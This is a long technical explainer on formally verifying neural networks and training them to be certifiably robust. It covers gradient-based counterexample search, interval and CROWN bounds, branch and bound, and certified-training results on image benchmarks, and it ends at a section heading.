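# Training neural networks to meet formal specifications, and searching for counterexamples with gradients

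## Specifications, proofs and attacks on neural networks

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically how a trained neural network behaves. Testing checks a network on a finite sample of inputs, whereas a proof covers every input in some region. Even the region containing one photograph and all versions of it with slightly brighter or darker pixels has far more images than any computer could check one at a time. The field grew in large part because image classifiers turned out to change their answers after alterations too small for a person to notice, and because engineers began to consider networks for aircraft, cars and robots, where one rare mistake can kill people.

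Proofs take a lot of computation, so researchers have also developed two techniques that need less. Developers can train a network in a way that makes a later proof easier to find. They can also search for inputs that violate the requirement, using gradients (rates of change) as training does.

### Networks, specifications and margins

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and applies a non-linear function to every entry. The most common choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If v is one layer's values, the next layer's values are ReLU(Wv + b), though the last layer usually omits the ReLU. Training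 sets the weights and biases, which are then held fixed during verification.

A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. If the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a single linear function, which is easy to analyse. But a network with n such neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states to analyse.

A specification consists of a region C of inputs and a condition on the output. Papers usually express the condition as one number, the margin h(x), which is positive exactly when the condition holds. The specification is then that h(x) > 0 for all x in C, and an input in C with h(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) showed that more complicated conditions can be written the same way. If several inequalities must all hold, the margin is the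 smallest of their individual margins, and if any one of them is enough, it is the largest. A few extra layers at the end of the network can compute either, so verifying any such specification means checking whether the minimum of h over C is positive.

Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other specification. For an image that a classifier labels correctly, C contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, and the specification requires it to be positive for every image in C. Classifiers not trained for robustness fail this specification badly. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a sloth that a network labels a race car, with more than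 99% confidence, after a change of at most 0.0078 in any pixel.

Other specifications cover large regions and come from the task the network performs. For instance, a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft should never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can debate the meaning of such a property. Local robustness is more of a convenience. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) pointed out that nobody can list all the points around which a classifier ought to be stable, and that the small neighbourhoods in use are somewhat arbitrary. The true region of images that deserve the same label is presumably larger and has an irregular shape that nobody knows how to write down. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues,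 2025) describes the usual workaround, which is to replace "all realistic inputs" with a union of small regions around the training examples.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how the methods differ. Let the margin be

h(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

At most one of the two ReLU terms is above zero at any x, so h(x) equals 1.5 − |x|. Its graph peaks at 1.5 in the middle and falls to 0.5 at both ends. The smallest margin is therefore 0.5, and the specification holds. Bunel and colleagues use nearly the same network, with two inputs, as their running example. For a real network, we can't read the smallest margin off a graph, so we have to bound it from above or below.

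### Searching from above

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard search for counterexamples. It has five steps:

1. Pick a random starting point inside C.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin with respect to the input, by the same backward pass that training uses for the weights.
3. Move every input coordinate a small fixed distance in whichever direction lowers the margin. Only the sign of the gradient counts here.
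4. If the point has left C, put it back at the nearest allowed point.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then start again from other random points and keep the lowest margin found.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this procedure standard. The paper describes it as increasing the classifier's loss, which has much the same effect as decreasing the margin.

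In the example, suppose the search starts at x = 0.3 with steps of 0.25. The margin decreases to the right, so the point moves to 0.55, then 0.8, then 1.05, which step 4 pulls back to 1. The margin there is 0.5. A search that starts to the left of zero ends at −1, where the margin is also 0.5. A search that starts at exactly zero does not move, because software conventionally takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be zero, and it returns a margin of 1.5. This is one reason for using many starting points. PGD finds no violation from any of these starting points.

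It has found the true minimum, but its output doesn't show that. Gradient descent stops where the objective is locally flat or at the edge of the region, whether or not that point is the lowest. Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that this matters less than it might seem. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found many separate peaks of the loss, all of similar height, with no extreme outliers. They also conceded that isolated worse points could exist where gradient methods do not find them. Any search does give an upper bound, since the smallest margin over C can be no larger than the margin at a point already evaluated. A program that only searches in this way is a falsifier, meaning that it can refute a specification but never prove one.

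### Bounding from below

Bound propagation starts with the limits on the input and computes, layer by layer, limits that the neurons cannot exceed. Interval bound propagation, the simplest version, keeps an independent lower and upper limit for each neuron. In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1], and the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is correct but useless, since it allows for a violation that no input causes. Because the method treats the two neurons as independent, even though both depend on x, it lets both ReLU terms equal 1 at once, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

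Linear relaxation keeps some of that information. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used form called CROWN. Suppose the input z of a ReLU neuron can range from l to u, with l negative and u positive. Such a neuron is called unstable, because whether it is active depends on where in the region the network's input lies. Over that range, the graph of the ReLU lies on or below the line u(z − l)/(u − l), and on or above any line αz with α between 0 and 1. CROWN replaces each unstable neuron with such a pair of lines and substitutes backwards from the output to the input, choosing the upper or lower line according to the sign of the neuron's coefficient. The result is a single linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin anywhere in C. Minimising a linear function over a box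 only requires setting each coordinate to whichever end makes the value smaller.

For the example, the upper lines are ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them cancels x and leaves 1, which gives the exact bound h(x) ≥ 0.5. Bounds for larger networks are not usually exact, because every unstable neuron adds some slack and the slack accumulates. The method's advantage is its speed. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Choosing the lines separately for each neuron also improved the certified bounds by up to 26% over the method that CROWN generalises.

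A search and a bound together enclose the unknown quantity:

proven lower bound ≤ smallest margin in C ≤ margin at the best point found.

If the number on the right is zero or less, the specification is false and the point is a counterexample. If the number on the left is above zero, the specification is true. In the example, intervals give −0.5 on the left and PGD gives 0.5 on the right, so the specification is neither proved nor refuted. The bound may be loose or the search may be weak, but the two numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

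### Closing the gap by splitting

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false statement, and complete if it settles every question given enough time. A single pass of bound propagation is sound but, as the −0.5 illustrates, incomplete. Verifiers usually gain completeness through branch and bound. When the bounds cannot settle a problem, this method splits it into smaller problems and bounds each one.

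We can split the example at x = 0. On the right half, x lies in [0, 1], so −x is never positive and ReLU(−x) is zero. Interval bounds then give h(x) ≥ 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the left half. The two halves cover C, so this proves the specification using only interval bounds, the crudest available. Splitting works here because it makes both neurons stable on each half.

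The algorithm generally keeps a list of unsettled pieces of the input region. It takes one, splits it, and computes a lower bound on each part. It discards any part whose lower bound is above zero, because that part cannot contain a counterexample. It also searches the parts for counterexamples, since finding one ends the computation. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) explains that any input in the region gives a valid upper bound, so rough heuristics are good enough for upper bounds, whereas each lower bound has to be proved.

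A verifier can cut the input region, as above, or pick an unstable neuron and treat its active and inactive states as separate cases. Cutting the input suits networks with only a few inputs. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and halving one pixel's range at a time makes little progress, so Bunel and colleagues developed a rule that takes little computation to choose which neuron to split instead. Even with few inputs, the choice of cut matters. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe two rules used in α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that descends from CROWN. The first cuts the longest side of the box. The second, which they often prefer, cuts the side with the largest product of length and coefficient in the linear lower bound, because that side contributes most to the slack.

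Li and colleagues also describe the order in which the tool typically works on control problems. It first runs PGD from a large batch of starting points, since finding a counterexample early makes further work unnecessary. If PGD finds none, the tool runs one pass of bound propagation, which is enough to settle many easy specifications. It uses branch and bound only on the rest. At this stage, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once, and the tool runs further searches inside the pieces. If the time limit expires while some pieces are unresolved, the tool returns "unknown".

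A proof about a neural network may not hold when the network runs, because the mathematics concerns real numbers and computers round. Some verifiers also use rounded numbers in their own calculations. Cordeiro and colleagues list the mismatch between the network a verifier analyses and the program that eventually runs as an unsolved problem in the field.

### Why exact verification is hard

Branch and bound may have to visit an enormous number of pieces, and there is reason to think no algorithm will avoid this in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. No known algorithm is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem. Their argument turns 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies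 a list of clauses, each of the form "this or that or the other", with negations allowed.

A 3-SAT formula can be written as a ReLU network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Negation is 1 − x, and a clause is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which equals 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The ReLU stops the value from rising above 1 when several inputs are true. The network outputs the sum of the clauses, which equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them hold. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when some input of 0s and 1s makes the network output that number, so a general method for answering such questions about networks would also solve every 3-SAT problem.

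One gap remains, because a network's inputs can be 0.5 as well as 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added a small gadget to rule out the values in between, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that every input between 0 and 1 passes it. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the other half of the argument, which must show that a claimed solution can always be checked quickly. The repaired result is stronger than the original, because it shows that the problem stays hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. The problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons is bounded, because a computer can then try every combination of neuron states and solve a linear problem for each.

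This kind of hardness concerns the worst case. A particular network may have few unstable neurons in the region of interest, or bounds tight enough to settle most pieces early. Both depend on how the network was trained.

### Training against an attack or against a bound

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ of a network to make its average loss small on the training examples. Mądry and colleagues framed robust training as a problem with two layers:

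minimise over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of the maximum over x′ in C(x) of the loss L(θ, x′, y).

Here y is the correct label and C(x) is the allowed region around x. The inner maximization finds the worst input in the region, and the outer minimization finds parameters that make the loss on that input as small as possible. Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so every practical method uses an estimate instead.

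Adversarial training estimates the maximum loss over the allowed inputs from below. For each training example, it runs PGD, takes the worst input found, and performs an ordinary training step on that input. A small loss is encouraging but doesn't prove that the network is robust, since a stronger search might find a worse input. Mądry and colleagues wrote that a small value of the min-max objective guarantees that no allowed attack succeeds. This is true of the exact objective, but not of the PGD estimate that their training minimises.

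Certified training uses bounds instead of attacks to estimate the maximum loss in a region from above. The usual classifier loss depends only on the correct class's score minus each other score, and it falls as any of these differences grows. Bound propagation gives a proven lower limit on each difference. The loss computed from these limits is at least as large as the loss at any input in the region, so if it is small, the worst-case loss is small too. The limits come from simple arithmetic on the weights, so gradient descent can reduce the loss computed from them like any other loss.

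A variation on the example shows how adversarial training and training on the interval bound change the weights differently. Suppose the two neurons have adjustable weights p and q, both starting at 1, so that h(x) = 1.5 − p·ReLU(x) − q·ReLU(−x). The true smallest margin is 1.5 minus the larger of p and q, while the interval bound is 1.5 − p − q. If PGD ends at x = 1, the margin there is 1.5 − p, and adversarial training lowers only p; q changes only after a later search ends at −1. Training on the interval bound lowers p and q together, whether or not both could cause a violation. Once each has fallen to 0.7, plain intervals prove a margin of 0.1 without splitting, although the true smallest margin is 0.8. The network has become easy to verify because training made it flatter than the specification required. A real classifier separates classes by responding to the input, so flattening that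 response reduces accuracy.

Researchers therefore report both clean accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy, the share for which a verifier also proves local robustness. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that networks with certified training generally do far worse on clean data than conventional ones. They also report that the methods with the best results still rely on interval bounds, even though these bounds are loose, and that complete verifiers often still cannot verify hard specifications within reasonable computing budgets.

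### From adversarial examples to a joint programme, 2013 to 2019

The search for inputs that violate a specification began with image classifiers. In December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, reported that a simple optimisation over an image's pixels could make a network misclassify it with an almost invisible change. They called the altered images adversarial examples and produced one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Networks still classified about half of handwritten digits correctly under random noise that made the digits barely readable, but optimised changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Adding adversarial examples to the training data cut a small network's error on ordinary test digits to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using a standard regulariser alone, though this figure does not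 measure resistance to attack.

Training on adversarial examples was at first too slow for wider use because each training step included a slow optimisation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described this obstacle and introduced a one-step attack that made such training fast enough to be practical. The attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Networks that resisted it could still be fooled by attacks that took many steps.

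Meanwhile, verification had been progressing slowly. Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle a single hidden layer of perhaps 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues' program Reluplex settled questions about prototype aircraft networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, by letting a neuron's recorded input and output be temporarily inconsistent, then repairing them. It splits on a neuron only after several repairs have failed, and splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine the states of the rest.

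PGD training followed in June 2017. The best networks of Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of more than 89% on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 46% on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) under the strongest attacks they had. In the same month, Goodfellow and Papernot explained why such figures could not show that a network was secure. Testing gives only a lower bound on the number of inputs that cause failure, and security requires an upper bound. They wrote that networks should be verified, but that researchers so far knew only how to test them.

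Researchers responded within months by training networks on bounds. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (November 2017), Wong and Kolter enclosed everything a network could output over the region in a larger convex set and trained the network against the worst point of that set. Solving the resulting linear problem for every training image would have taken far too long, but they showed that one modified backward pass through the network gives a valid bound on its solution. Their digit classifier's test error provably stayed below 5.8% under any attack of size ε = 0.1. At the same time, Raghunathan and colleagues developed another relaxation, restricted to two-layer networks, that guaranteed an error of at most 35%. Several other groups published training methods based on bounds in 2018, and two of the papers came from the AI company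 DeepMind.

By March 2019, Kohli and colleagues at DeepMind had described the separate tracks of efficient testing, training for consistency with a specification, and formal proof as parts of one engineering programme, modelled on how programmers find and remove bugs. They warned that testing by attack tends to overestimate how well a network meets its specification, since many models that looked robust had essentially no accuracy against stronger attacks. They proposed using bounds during training as well as after it, which requires a bound that is quick to compute and that gradient descent can improve. Their leading candidate was interval bound propagation, the method that gives −0.5 in the example above.

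## An image classifier trained on interval bounds

In October 2018, researchers at DeepMind released *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues revised as *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019). Earlier work had suggested that training for provable robustness needed tight bounds, which take more computation. Gowal and colleagues trained their classifiers on interval bounds, the loosest in use, and certified more images than their competitors on most benchmarks. Earlier attempts to train on interval bounds had given unstable results. Gowal and colleagues used a different loss and a slow training schedule, which together let the weights change until the loose bound became nearly exact.

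### Passing a box through each layer

Suppose the values v entering a layer lie in a box with centre μ and radius r, so that each v_j is within r_j of μ_j. An affine layer computes Wv + b. If we write v = μ + d, the output is (Wμ + b) + Wd, and only Wd varies. Its i-th entry is the sum of the products W_ij·d_j. That sum is largest when every d_j has size r_j and the same sign as W_ij, and smallest when every d_j has the opposite sign. The outputs therefore lie in a box with

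centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns a range from l to u into the range from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u).

These ranges are exact for each neuron, given the box that enters the layer. The bounds become loose because the method treats the neurons' ranges as independent when it computes the next layer. Computing all the bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small digit classifier, one epoch (a pass through all the training images) took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training. An epoch with a scaled-up version of Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes.

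Gowal and colleagues get a tighter bound at the last layer by subtracting the rival class's row of final weights from the correct class's row, then bounding the difference in scores directly. Suppose the correct class scores 2v and a rival class scores v, where v is between 0 and 1. Bounding the two scores separately gives a lower limit of 0 − 1 = −1 on their difference. Subtracting first gives v, which is never below 0.

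### The loss and its schedule

The training loss has two parts:

L = κ · (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case score differences).

The worst-case differences come from the interval bounds at radius ε. Training changes both κ and ε as it proceeds:

1. During warm-up, ε is 0 and κ is 1, which is ordinary training.
2. During ramp-up, ε rises linearly to its target while κ falls to a half or to zero.
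3. Training then continues with both values fixed and a lower learning rate.

For CIFAR-10, the warm-up lasted 5,000 steps and the ramp-up 50,000, out of 100,000 steps in total. The target ε was 10% larger than the radius used in testing, because networks trained with a larger radius generalised better.

The gradual increase in ε is essential. On digits at ε = 0.4, no network trained without it got above 11.35% accuracy, which a network could match by always answering "1". At the full radius, an untrained network's intervals are so wide that the worst-case loss gives gradient descent little useful information.

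### What training does to the bound

The small network from the previous section shows what changes. Let

h(x) = b − p·ReLU(x) − q·ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1,

with p and q positive. As before, the interval bound is b − p − q and the true minimum is b − max(p, q), so the bound is too low by the smaller of the two weights. Training on the bound lowers both weights together. When the smaller one reaches zero, the bound becomes exact, but h has lost its peak and slopes on one side at most.

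Other training examples normally prevent this. Suppose that inputs near −3 and 3 belong to another class, so h should be negative at every point within 1 of either. The original network, with b = 1.5 and p = q = 1, meets all three specifications with a margin of 0.5, but intervals can't prove the middle one. Changing b, p and q can't fix this without breaking another specification. Proving the middle one requires b > p + q, while getting the right answer at 2 and −2 requires b < 2p and b < 2q, which together imply b < p + q.

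A network whose hidden biases can also change has a way out:

h(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1).

This function is flat at 0.5 between −1 and 1, and falls to −0.5 at x = −2 and x = 2. Both neurons are inactive throughout the middle region, and exactly one is active throughout each outer region, so the interval bounds are exact. The margins are as large as before. The only change is that the bends in the graph have moved from the regions into the gaps between them.

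Gowal and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons on 13 points in a square. The interval box around the possible outputs was far too large at first but fitted much more closely after 800 steps. Adapting to tighten the bounds uses up capacity. The first-layer filters of their image classifiers became very sparse, and *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* concludes that interval training strongly limits what a network of a given size can do, so larger networks are often preferable.

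### Results on photographs

Networks are often easiest to verify with the same bound used to train them, so Gowal and colleagues used an exact solver for all of their main comparisons. They gave it ten minutes per image, and if neither it nor a less computationally demanding fallback method settled an image, they counted that image as a failure. They also ran PGD with 200 steps from 10 random starts. For one handwritten 8, at ε = 0.1, PGD found no counterexample, but the exact solver found an altered image that the network classified as a 2.

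The paper reports error rates, and subtracting them from 100% gives these accuracies:

| Training method | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255** | | | |
| Standard | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 79.7% | 24.1% | not settled |
| Scaled-up Wong and Kolter | 29.0% | 21.9% | 20.8% |
| Interval bounds | 49.5% | 34.8% | 32.0% |
| **ImageNet at 64 × 64, ε = 1/255** | | | |
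| Standard | 51.2% | 0% | not settled |
| Adversarial | 48.5% | 30.0% | not settled |
| Interval bounds | 16.0% | 9.1% | 6.1% |

The previous best certified accuracy for a single network on CIFAR-10 at this radius was about 22%. Among networks of the sizes tested, the interval-trained network also resisted PGD better than the adversarially trained one, though Mądry and colleagues' own network had done better than either. Shi, Wang and colleagues note in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* that the CIFAR-10 result also involved some adversarial training, so it may not be due to interval training alone.

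The interval bound was almost exact at the larger radius, ε = 8/255, where intervals alone certified 31.6% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 32.0% for the exact solver. At ε = 2/255, intervals certified 44.1% and the solver certified 50.0%. The scaled-up Wong and Kolter method had a better published result, 53.9%, only in this second setting.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the network had 1.8 million hidden neurons, too many for the exact solver, so the certificates come from intervals alone. The verified error was 93.87%, which means the network had proofs for about one image in sixteen. A random or constant classifier would have an error of 99.9%, and Gowal and colleagues knew of no earlier network with a meaningful guarantee on this dataset. However, interval training cut clean accuracy by more than two thirds, so the network is still a poor classifier.

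### Shortening the training

The CIFAR-10 network needed 3,200 epochs. In 2020, some of CROWN's developers proposed CROWN-IBP to make the early part of training more stable. It computes intervals for the hidden neurons, uses them to draw CROWN's lines, then makes a single backward substitution from the output, whereas full CROWN repeats the backward substitution for every layer. During ramp-up, training mixes the two bounds. The interval bound's weight is ε divided by its target value, and the CROWN-based bound gets the remaining weight, so by the end training uses only intervals. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 to 33.1%, still with 3,200 epochs.

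In 2021, Shi and colleagues traced the need for long schedules to two problems. The first is that interval widths grow very quickly from layer to layer in an untrained network. Standard initial weights have random signs, so their contributions partly cancel and the values stay about the same size across layers. Nothing cancels in the interval radius |W|r, because every entry of |W| is non-negative. With a common initialisation, each layer multiplies the expected width by √n/4, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. For the largest layer in their experiments, with n = 32,768, that factor is about 45. Shi and colleagues drew the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which keeps the expected width constant from layer to layer.

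The other fault is too many dead neurons. A ReLU neuron that is inactive throughout the region outputs zero, so its interval has no width. Switching neurons off is an easy way to tighten the bound, but a network with many dead neurons classifies badly. After every layer, Shi and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales values to a standard mean and spread. During ramp-up, they also penalised growth in the intervals and imbalance between active and inactive neurons.

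Their best network reached a certified accuracy of 35.0% after 160 epochs. Training took under three hours on one graphics processor, while a faster version of CROWN-IBP took more than 14 hours on four and reached 33.4%. Batch normalisation accounted for most of the improvement. With 160 epochs of training, it raised average certified accuracy from 30.6% to 33.0%, and the other changes together brought it to 34.4%. The new initialisation helped only when used with the penalties, and slightly lowered certified accuracy without them.

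Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 trials per benchmark for each method and found that the gradual shift from clean to worst-case loss, which some researchers had come to treat as unnecessary, was crucial for both interval training and CROWN-IBP. At ε = 2/255, tuning improved CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy by almost six percentage points over the best published results. At ε = 8/255, they found only marginal progress by any method since interval training began.

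### Why do looser bounds train better networks?

In the small example, CROWN's bound is b − max(p, q), which is exact. Training on it would lower only the larger weight, which causes the worst case. In general, though, training on tighter bounds usually doesn't produce better networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) still describes tighter relaxations as consistently worse for training. The leading methods, such as SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP, combine interval bounds with attacks.

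Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five bounds on the same convolutional network for digits, at ε = 0.3. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained network as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so higher means tighter. Two of the bounds, DeepZ and hBox, have not been described yet. DeepZ encloses each unstable neuron between two parallel lines and is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bound. hBox uses intervals for unstable neurons and exact linear expressions for the rest.

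| Bound used in training | Tightness | Loss free of jumps | Loss simple in the weights | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, never shifting to intervals | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

The hBox result shows that the problem is in the optimisation. On any network, hBox certifies every image that intervals certify, so the best network for hBox must be at least as good as the best one for intervals. Gradient descent failed to find that network.

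#### Jumps and curvature in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues identified two properties that make a bound hard to optimise. One is discontinuity. An example is the one-neuron network ReLU(x + w) + 1, where the input x and the adjustable weight w both lie between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is always 1, and intervals give exactly 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between it and the ReLU. When w is at or below zero, the slope is 0 and the bound is 1. As soon as w rises above zero, the slope becomes 1 and the bound drops to w. A tiny change in the network can therefore lower the bound from 1 to almost 0. The gradient on one side of the jump gives no information about the value on the other. A large network can have a jump like this at every unstable neuron.

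The other property is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. CROWN and DeepZ use an upper line with slope u/(u − l), where u and l depend on the weights. Each layer combines these fractions, so the degree of the resulting formula can grow exponentially with depth. Such functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

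Across four datasets, no tighter bound consistently beat intervals. This is only a correlation, since the five bounds differ in many ways. To isolate the effect of the jumps, Jovanović and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they loosened the interval bound, either smoothly or with an adjustable number of jumps. The versions with jumps were always tighter than the smooth one. At one level of loosening, the smooth version trained to 73.4% certified accuracy and the version with the fewest jumps to 78.3%, so the extra tightness helped more than a few jumps hurt. With more jumps, certified accuracy fell to 68.0%, then 24.9%, and finally 11.3%, which is no better than a constant answer, and looseness can't explain this drop.

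They also tried to repair the tighter bounds. Removing the jumps from CROWN, for example, made it much looser. None of the modified bounds produced better networks than interval bounds did.

#### Smoothing the loss

If the shape of the loss is the obstacle, smoothing it should let tight bounds win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at a set of weights θ with its average over random nearby weights:

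L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + noise), where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

They proved that, under mild conditions, the averaged loss has no jumps and has derivatives of every order. On a small digit network, setting σ to 10⁻⁶ left the loss rough, 5·10⁻⁵ removed a bad local minimum, and 5·10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues estimated it in two ways. One compares the loss at pairs of opposite random changes to the weights and needs no gradients. With this method, CROWN's bound did better than intervals in all four settings they tried. On digits at ε = 0.1, it certified 91.5% of images, against 87.0% for intervals. These runs used small networks and started from adversarially trained weights. Intervals with ordinary gradients still did better than smoothed CROWN at the larger radii, certifying 25.7% of CIFAR-10 images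 at ε = 8/255, against 22.2%.

The other method averages the ordinary gradient at two randomly altered copies of the weights and is up to 40 times faster. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, certified accuracy was 45.4% with intervals, 53.2% with CROWN and 54.9% with smoothed CROWN, so most of the improvement came from CROWN's tighter bound rather than from smoothing. A wider five-layer network with 1.25 million parameters reached 59.3% with smoothed CROWN, compared with 56.0% for an interval-trained seven-layer network with 17 million parameters. CROWN was too computationally demanding to train the seven-layer network.

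The paradox is weaker at small radii, where tighter bounds sometimes give better results without any help. Kaulen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tuned CROWN-IBP. At ε = 2/255, they got the best certified accuracy by keeping substantial weight on the CROWN-based bound until the end, while at 8/255 they had to reduce that weight almost to zero. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii require stronger regularisation, and they accept that factors other than the shape of the loss may contribute to the paradox.

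#### Networks that fit the bound

The tightness figures in the comparison of five bounds are for an ordinary network, but training on intervals changes the network. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures this change with propagation tightness, the width of the smallest box that contains all possible outputs divided by the width of the interval box. A value of 1 means the intervals are exact.

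For a network of two linear layers without ReLUs, the smallest box has radius |W₂W₁|ε and the interval box has radius |W₂||W₁|ε. The interval box can be wider because taking absolute values before multiplying the matrices prevents terms with opposite signs from cancelling. The two radii are equal only if, for each pair of input and output, every path through the hidden layer contributes with the same sign.

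This condition severely restricts the signs of the weights. If all the weights are non-zero and one output rises with both of two inputs, a second output must rise with both or fall with both, because three of the four signs determine the fourth. With d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free. For d = 10, that is 19 out of 100.

For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues measured the ratio for very small regions around real images. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, training made an enormous difference:

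| Training method | ε | Propagation tightness | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% |
| Intervals | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% |
| Intervals | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% |

On the adversarially trained network at the smaller radius, the interval box was about a thousand times wider than necessary. After interval training, it was only about a quarter wider than necessary. This helps explain how such a loose bound can succeed and why clean accuracy falls. In a similar experiment across many radii, forcing the network to fit intervals reduced certified accuracy when ε was at most 0.005, because the loss of accuracy outweighed the gain in provability, and increased it when ε was 0.01 or more.

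The same ratio explains which network shapes work best. In an untrained network, tightness falls in proportion to 1/√width but exponentially with depth, so a deeper network needs much more correction. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with interval bounds, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at 7 layers. Widening the 7-layer network kept improving its certified accuracy, though by less each time.

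### What interval-certified networks can express

Baader and colleagues proved in 2020, as Jovanović and colleagues recount, that networks certified by intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Accurate interval-certified networks therefore exist, but they are hard to find. Converting an arbitrary network into a form that intervals can analyse is NP-hard, according to *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021).

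That paper also proves that approximation can never quite become perfection. Return to the three points −3, 0 and 3, where the middle one has its own class. The network 1.5 − |x| changes its answer exactly halfway between neighbours, so it is robust at every radius below 1.5. Intervals can prove this for the middle point only below 0.75. Moving the bends outwards to −t and t, with t below 1.5, gives

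h(x) = 1.5 − t − ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(−x − t),

which changes its answer at the same places. Intervals can now prove the middle point's robustness at every radius below (1.5 + t)/2. With t = 1 the limit is 1.25, and with t = 1.4 it is 1.45. It approaches 1.5 but never reaches it, so there is always some radius at which the network is robust and intervals fail to prove it.

The theorem extends this failure from one family of networks to all feed-forward ReLU networks, whatever their shape. For a one-dimensional dataset of just three points, interval bounds cannot prove any such network completely robust, even though a network with one hidden layer can always be completely robust.

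## The same classifier trained on bounds and attacks together

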